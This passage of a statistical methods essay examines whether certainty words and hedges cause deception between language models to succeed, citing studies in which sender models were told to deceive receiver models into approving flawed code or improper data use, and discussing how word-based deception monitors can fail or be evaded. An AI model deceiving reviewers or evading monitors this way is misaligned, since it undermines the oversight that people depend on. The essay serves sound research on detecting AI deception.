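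Even a real predictor of success can make a poor monitor, because the monitor doesn't know which messages are deceptive. The risk from a message is

P(deceptive and works) = P(deceptive) × P(works | deceptive)

Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are deceptive, and half of the deceptive messages and half of the honest ones contain a maximizer such as "completely". Deceptive messages with a maximizer succeed 54% of the time, and those without one succeed 36% of the time. A monitor that flags every message containing a maximizer will flag 5,000 messages, of which 135, or about one in 37, mislead somebody. Another 90 messages that mislead somebody will be among the 5,000 it doesn't flag.

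### Two models with different habits

Those two success rates, 54% and 36%, can arise even if maximizers have no effect. In the invented figures below, model A misleads 60% of its receivers and uses maximizers in 80% of its messages, while model B misleads 30% and uses them in 20%.

| Model and wording | Messages | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a maximizer | 80 | 48 | 60% |
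| A, without | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| B, with a maximizer | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| B, without | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Both models, with a maximizer | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Both models, without | 100 | 36 | 36% |

The association is real and would predict success in new games between the same two models. It would fail if a monitor read only A's messages, or if it were applied to a third model with A's vocabulary and B's success rate. The quiz experiment had a milder case of this second problem, in which DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but persuaded less. Deleting every maximizer from the 200 messages would still leave 90 successes.

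Comparing messages within each model removes this confound, and a large study of deception between models shows how much difference that can make. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model could get another to approve a request that the second model had grounds to reject under the rules. Each request concerned a plan for using personal data, a piece of code with a security flaw, or a research report that had to follow a registered plan. Six models acted as senders and three as receivers.

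When the prompt told the sender to deceive, receivers approved 43% of requests in conversations with a false claim and 27% in conversations without one. Four senders produced enough conversations of both kinds for a separate comparison, and the gap was smaller than 16 points for each of them.

| Sender | Conversations with a false claim | Approved, with a false claim | Approved, without | Gap in points |
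|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 52% | 42% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 18% | 5% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94% | 46% | 39% | 7 |
| All six senders | 79% | 43% | 27% | 16 |

Much of the difference comes from Sonnet 4.6, which refused to deceive in 69% of its conversations and seldom won approval. It supplied about half of all the conversations without a false claim, which lowered the approval rate for that group. A study that pooled models to test certainty words would likewise mix differences between models with any effect of the words.

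Comparing messages from the same model leaves out anything the model gains from its usual style, as the Mini-Mafia formula does. Comparing the models' usual styles with each other would include that gain, but there are only six senders, and they differ in many other ways.

### Length, difficulty and doubt

Longer messages have more room for both maximizers and arguments. Suppose each word has a 1 in 200 chance of being a maximizer, so a 50-word message has a 22% chance of containing at least one and a 200-word message has a 63% chance. If short messages mislead 30% of receivers and long ones 50%, and the two lengths are equally common, messages with a maximizer will succeed 45% of the time and those without one 36% of the time, even though maximizers have no effect on success.

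Density avoids this error, but researchers still have to adjust for length, and the adjustment can be imprecise. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues attributed 6.54 points of Claude's advantage to length when length was the only text feature in their model. When they added wording and emotional tone, the estimate fell to the 4.84 points mentioned earlier, which had a very wide interval.

Some lies are also easier to get away with, and a sender may word those differently. In the code reviews that Smith, Guo and colleagues ran, receivers approved requests with a false claim only slightly more often than those without one (48% against 44%). In the personal-data reviews, the figures were 48% and 16%. The researchers counted a claim as false only if the documents contradicted it, and the code-review senders often invented facts that no document covered, such as which traffic a server admits.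 In a sample of 30 code approvals without a false claim, 24 rested at least partly on such statements. If senders say "definitely" more often about things nobody can check, the word will correlate with success because those lies are hard to detect. Only comparing the same lie in different wordings removes this problem.

The receiver's doubts can also affect how the sender words the message. In the invented figures below, suspicious receivers are harder to mislead, and their questions lead the sender to hedge more.

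| Receiver and wording | Messages | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, hedged | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Trusting, not hedged | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| Suspicious, hedged | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Suspicious, not hedged | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All hedged | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| All not hedged | 100 | 48 | 48% |

If a message's likely failure leads the model to hedge, hedging will correlate with failure without causing it. This is *reverse causation*.

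A researcher can avoid the problem by using only the first message, which the sender writes before the receiver has replied. But deception may have had little effect by the receiver's first reply. In the approval study, an instruction to deceive raised approvals by 5.0 points at that reply and by 31.3 points at the end of the conversation. The sender wrote later messages only to receivers who had not yet approved.

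Another option is to measure belief after every message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Such ratings let a researcher see when belief moved and compare messages sent to people who held the same belief at that moment. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their minds, while the other 40 moved a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Certainty words late in a conversation of the second kind would come after most of the change they might seem to explain. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions can change how people respond.

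Moore and colleagues also had a language model score GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. In a subset of 32 conversations, people's beliefs changed less when GPT-5 appealed more to authority. The analysis related the average score over a conversation to the total change in belief, so it can't show whether these appeals put people off or whether GPT-5 made more of them because people were resistant. They describe the result as correlational and exploratory.

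### One sender, opposite effects

A causal effect can also differ between receivers. The table shows how the approval rate changed, in percentage points, when Smith and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to deceive.

| Receiver | Personal data | Code | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −10 | +11 | +27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +85 | +59 | +16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +83 | +14 | +16 |

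In the personal-data reviews, the instruction almost guaranteed approval from two receivers but made it less likely from the third. In one rejection, Sonnet 4.6 called Gemini's evidence "an unverifiable, in-conversation fabrication". The same instruction helped Gemini with the same receiver when the request was about a research report. This reversal is unlikely to be chance, because both the negative and the positive result remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Two of the smaller positive results, +11 for Sonnet and +16 for Gemma, are not significant after that correction.

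The design exaggerates the positive effects somewhat. Conversations with the instruction continued after a rejection, giving the receiver more chances to approve, while those without it ended at the receiver's first decision. Extra chances cannot explain a fall in approvals, so the −10 if anything understates the drop.

The average over the three receivers in the personal-data reviews is +53 points, which does not represent any of them. A study that used only Gemma and GPT-5.4 Mini would have missed the reversal, and a monitor built on its results would be wrong about Sonnet. Smith and colleagues varied the sender's instructions and did not count hedges, certainty words or stated odds. But if the effect of a whole deception strategy can change sign with the receiver, the effect of a single word such as "definitely" might too.

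### Why mediation analysis leaves the confounds in place

The quiz experiment randomly assigned people to Claude or a human persuader, which makes its mediation results look causal. But the indirect effect, *a* × *b*, is causal only if four conditions hold:

1. No unmeasured factor affects both who the persuader is and compliance.
2. No unmeasured factor affects both who the persuader is and the wording.
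3. No unmeasured factor affects both the wording and compliance.
4. Nothing else that differs because of the persuader affects both the wording and compliance.

Random assignment secures the first two conditions, which concern the persuader, but not the last two, because nobody assigned the words.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. An AI makes a strong argument in 80% of its chats and human persuaders in 40% of theirs. Strong arguments persuade 60% of people and weak ones 30%, whatever the wording. Persuaders of both kinds use a maximizer in 60% of strong arguments and 20% of weak ones. In 1,000 chats each, this gives:

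| Persuader and wording | Chats | People who comply | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with a maximizer | 520 | 300 | 57.7% |
| AI, without | 480 | 240 | 50.0% |
| Human, with a maximizer | 360 | 180 | 50.0% |
| Human, without | 640 | 240 | 37.5% |

The AI persuades 54% of people and the humans 42%, a total effect of 12 points. The AI uses maximizers in 52% of chats and the humans in 36%, so *a*, the difference in wording, is 0.16. With the type of persuader held constant, chats with a maximizer have 7.7 points more compliance for the AI and 12.5 more for the humans. A standard regression combines these into a *b* of 10.0 points. The indirect effect is therefore

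0.16 × 10.0 = 1.6 points

The true figure is zero, because the persuasion was due entirely to strong arguments. By coincidence, 1.6 is close to the 1.53 points that Liu and colleagues estimated for maximizers. This shows that a moderate confound would be enough to produce an estimate of that size, though it doesn't prove that argument strength explains their result.

Collecting more chats would not help, since the confidence interval would shrink around the wrong number. Adding more text features helps only if they capture what was missing. In the quiz, once Liu and colleagues included word count, tone and three kinds of wording, the direct effect of Claude fell to 1.73 points and was no longer statistically significant. The standard error was 3.57 points, so the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +9 points. That range is too wide to show that these five features explain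 nearly all of Claude's advantage.

A researcher could instead randomise an instruction about wording, telling half of the senders to sound certain. The comparison is fair if it includes every message written under each instruction. If it includes only the messages that followed the instruction, it is no longer fair, because the sender's behaviour determines which messages count. In the personal-data reviews, the instruction to deceive raised GPT-5.4's approval rate with Sonnet 4.6 by 6.7 points, which could be chance after correction for the number of tests. When Smith and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5.4 made a false claim and later admitted it, the estimate became a drop of 16.7 points. Perhaps GPT-5.4 told outright lies mainly when its other arguments were failing.

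There is a way to use all the conversations and still estimate the effect of the lies themselves. Over the three kinds of review, the instruction raised approvals by 31.4 points and the share of conversations with a false claim by 75.3 points. Dividing the first by the second gives an effect per deceptive attempt:

31.4 / 0.753 = 41.7 points

This method works only if the instruction changes approvals solely through false claims. Smith and colleagues found signs that it also changes them in other ways, since approvals under the instruction were 18 points above the usual rate even without a false claim. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 36 points. A few estimates for single pairs of models also exceeded 100 points, which is impossible. An instruction to sound certain would have the same weakness, since a sender who follows it may also invent more facts or write longer messages.

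### Many messages, few games

A game may contain dozens of messages but only one result. Treating each message as a separate test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The usual correction is the *design effect*:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ<sub>w</sub> × ρ<sub>s</sub>

Here *m* is the number of messages per game, ρ<sub>w</sub> is how alike the messages within a game are in wording, and ρ<sub>s</sub> is how alike they are in outcome. Both run from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a study has 100 games of 20 messages each. Every message in a game shares its result, so ρ<sub>s</sub> is 1, and if ρ<sub>w</sub> is 0.3,

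*D* = 1 + 19 × 0.3 × 1 = 6.7

The 2,000 messages are worth about 300 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is about 2.6 times as wide as the naive one.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one density and one outcome per game. Liu and colleagues similarly analysed one compliance score for each of 697 quiz takers, although their data included 6,521 chats with Claude or a human persuader. A researcher who wants to keep the messages separate can use standard errors that account for their grouping within games. A test of prediction must also put all of a game's messages in either the fitting data or the test data, because a rule fitted to half of them already contains information about the other half.

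Games can share a scenario or a model as well. Smith and colleagues collected more than 52,000 usable conversations in four of their settings, all from the same seven scenarios. These conversations provide plenty of evidence about those scenarios but much less about others. The confidence intervals show how precisely the results were measured for these scenarios and models, but don't account for how much the results would vary with new ones.

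### Twelve chances of a false positive

Testing three features (hedges, certainty words and stated odds) against four measures of success takes twelve tests. If no real relation exists, each test still has a 5% chance of looking significant. For independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 46%

Measures of success usually overlap, since a receiver who believes a lie tends to act on it, and this somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Unreported choices raise that chance because they add tests. A researcher who tries three word lists for each of 12 tests has run 36 tests, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 84%.

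The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, a result needs a *p*-value below 0.0042 instead of 0.05. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of receivers choosing B in the urn game, a study would then need about 165 games per group instead of 95. Naming one main test in advance avoids most of this increase, and researchers can still use the other eleven to find ideas for a new study.

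The negative relation that Moore and colleagues found for appeals to authority is fragile on its own. Its *p*-value was .048, which would not pass a threshold of .017, corrected for the three kinds of appeal they tested. They found the same relation in 750 conversations from an earlier study (*p* = .031). That *p*-value also misses the corrected threshold, although it would be stronger evidence if they had singled out authority before looking at the second data set. Agreement between the two data sets makes chance a less likely explanation, but reverse causation could still affect both.

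### When no correlation appears

A study may find no relation between wording and success because it is too small. With 100 games per group and success rates near 50%, the 95% interval for a difference is about ±14 percentage points, so a result of zero is compatible with a large benefit or harm. To claim that wording makes no important difference, a researcher first has to choose the smallest difference that would be important, such as 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within ±5 points. With about 1,200 games per group, the interval narrows to ±4 points.

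Bad word lists also make effects look smaller than they are. If half of the variation in a word count reflects real differences in emphasis and the rest is random miscounting, the estimated effect will be about half the true one.

Even if wording and success are measured perfectly, they can be uncorrelated when wording affects success, because a skilled sender fits its words to the receiver. Suppose "definitely" misleads 60% of trusting receivers and 40% of wary ones, while "perhaps" misleads 40% of the trusting and 60% of the wary. A sender who can tell them apart will write "definitely" to the trusting and "perhaps" to the wary. Both words then succeed 60% of the time, so the correlation is zero. If the sender chose its words at random, its success rate would fall to 50%. The better senders are at fitting their words to the receiver, the less we can learn about the effect of wording from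 a correlation in their messages.

### Eight versions of one lie

Randomly assigning the wording addresses all of these confounds at once. In the urn game, the researcher can write one false claim, that B is the better urn, with and without a hedge, a certainty word and stated odds, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 messages.

| Wording | Without stated odds | With stated odds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "B is the better urn." | "B is the better urn. It pays 70% of the time." |
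| Hedge | "I think B is the better urn." | "I think B is the better urn. It pays 70% of the time." |
| Certainty word | "B is definitely the better urn." | "B is definitely the better urn. It pays 70% of the time." |
| Both | "I think B is definitely the better urn." | "I think B is definitely the better urn. It pays 70% of the time." |

Each receiver sees one randomly chosen message and picks an urn before any ball is drawn. Another group sees no message, as a baseline. A third group sees truthful messages in the same eight wordings, with A in place of B. If "definitely" increases choices of A as much as choices of B, it makes messages in general more persuasive, not just deceptive ones.

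The design is efficient because every receiver contributes to all three comparisons. With 1,600 receivers, 200 per message, the effect of a hedge is the difference in success rate between the 800 who saw one and the 800 who did not, with an interval of about ±5 points. The interval is twice as wide for estimating whether a hedge works differently next to a certainty word, so matching that precision would take four times as many receivers.

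One lie about urns is a narrow basis for a general claim, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with dozens of false statements, each in all eight versions. The receivers should also vary, and could include people who have never drawn a ball, people who have drawn several, and different language models.

Language models can't simply stand in for people as receivers. Moore and colleagues built simulated receivers and compared GPT-5's arguments with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. An ordinary language model playing the receiver changed its belief more after repetition than after real arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition shifted its belief by 89 points out of 100 and GPT-5's arguments by less than one. The naive persuader ranked second of six with this receiver and last with a simulated receiver that had an explicit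 set of linked beliefs. An experiment on wording could also reach a conclusion that holds only for one kind of simulated receiver.

A second step tests prediction, using messages that models write freely. The researcher fits a rule for predicting success from wording to games between some models, then applies it unchanged to games where both the sender and the receiver are new. The rule should predict better than a forecast that gives every message the average success rate, and better than one that uses only message length. The two steps can give different results, and the practical conclusion depends on both.

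| Assigned wording changes choices | Wording predicts success with unseen models | Use in a monitor | Use of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes, while senders keep their habits | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

The second row would fit the view that wording reflects the sender's role or model. The third could describe skilled senders who match their words to each receiver. A monitor that looks for particular words would weaken if developers trained their models to avoid them, because the models could drop the words and deceive just as well.

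The experiment would also distinguish between the other two views. If certainty words raise the share of receivers who choose B, and hedges lower it, confident wording helps deception. If only stated odds affect the choice, a message's claims matter more than its tone, though the researcher would still have to vary the number to learn whether receivers respond to its size or just its presence. If the effects change direction between receivers, any advice about wording would have to specify which receivers it applies to.

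The main weakness is that the messages may sound unnatural. "I think B is definitely the better urn" is an odd thing to write, and a receiver may distrust it for that reason rather than because it contains a hedge. Independent readers can rate how natural each version sounds, and the researcher can drop or rewrite the worst. Letting a language model rewrite the message more freely would make it smoother, but could also change the claim. The experiment also uses all eight versions equally often, while real senders may hardly ever use some of them. Weighting each version by how often models write it would give a better estimate for real messages, but would widen the margin of error.
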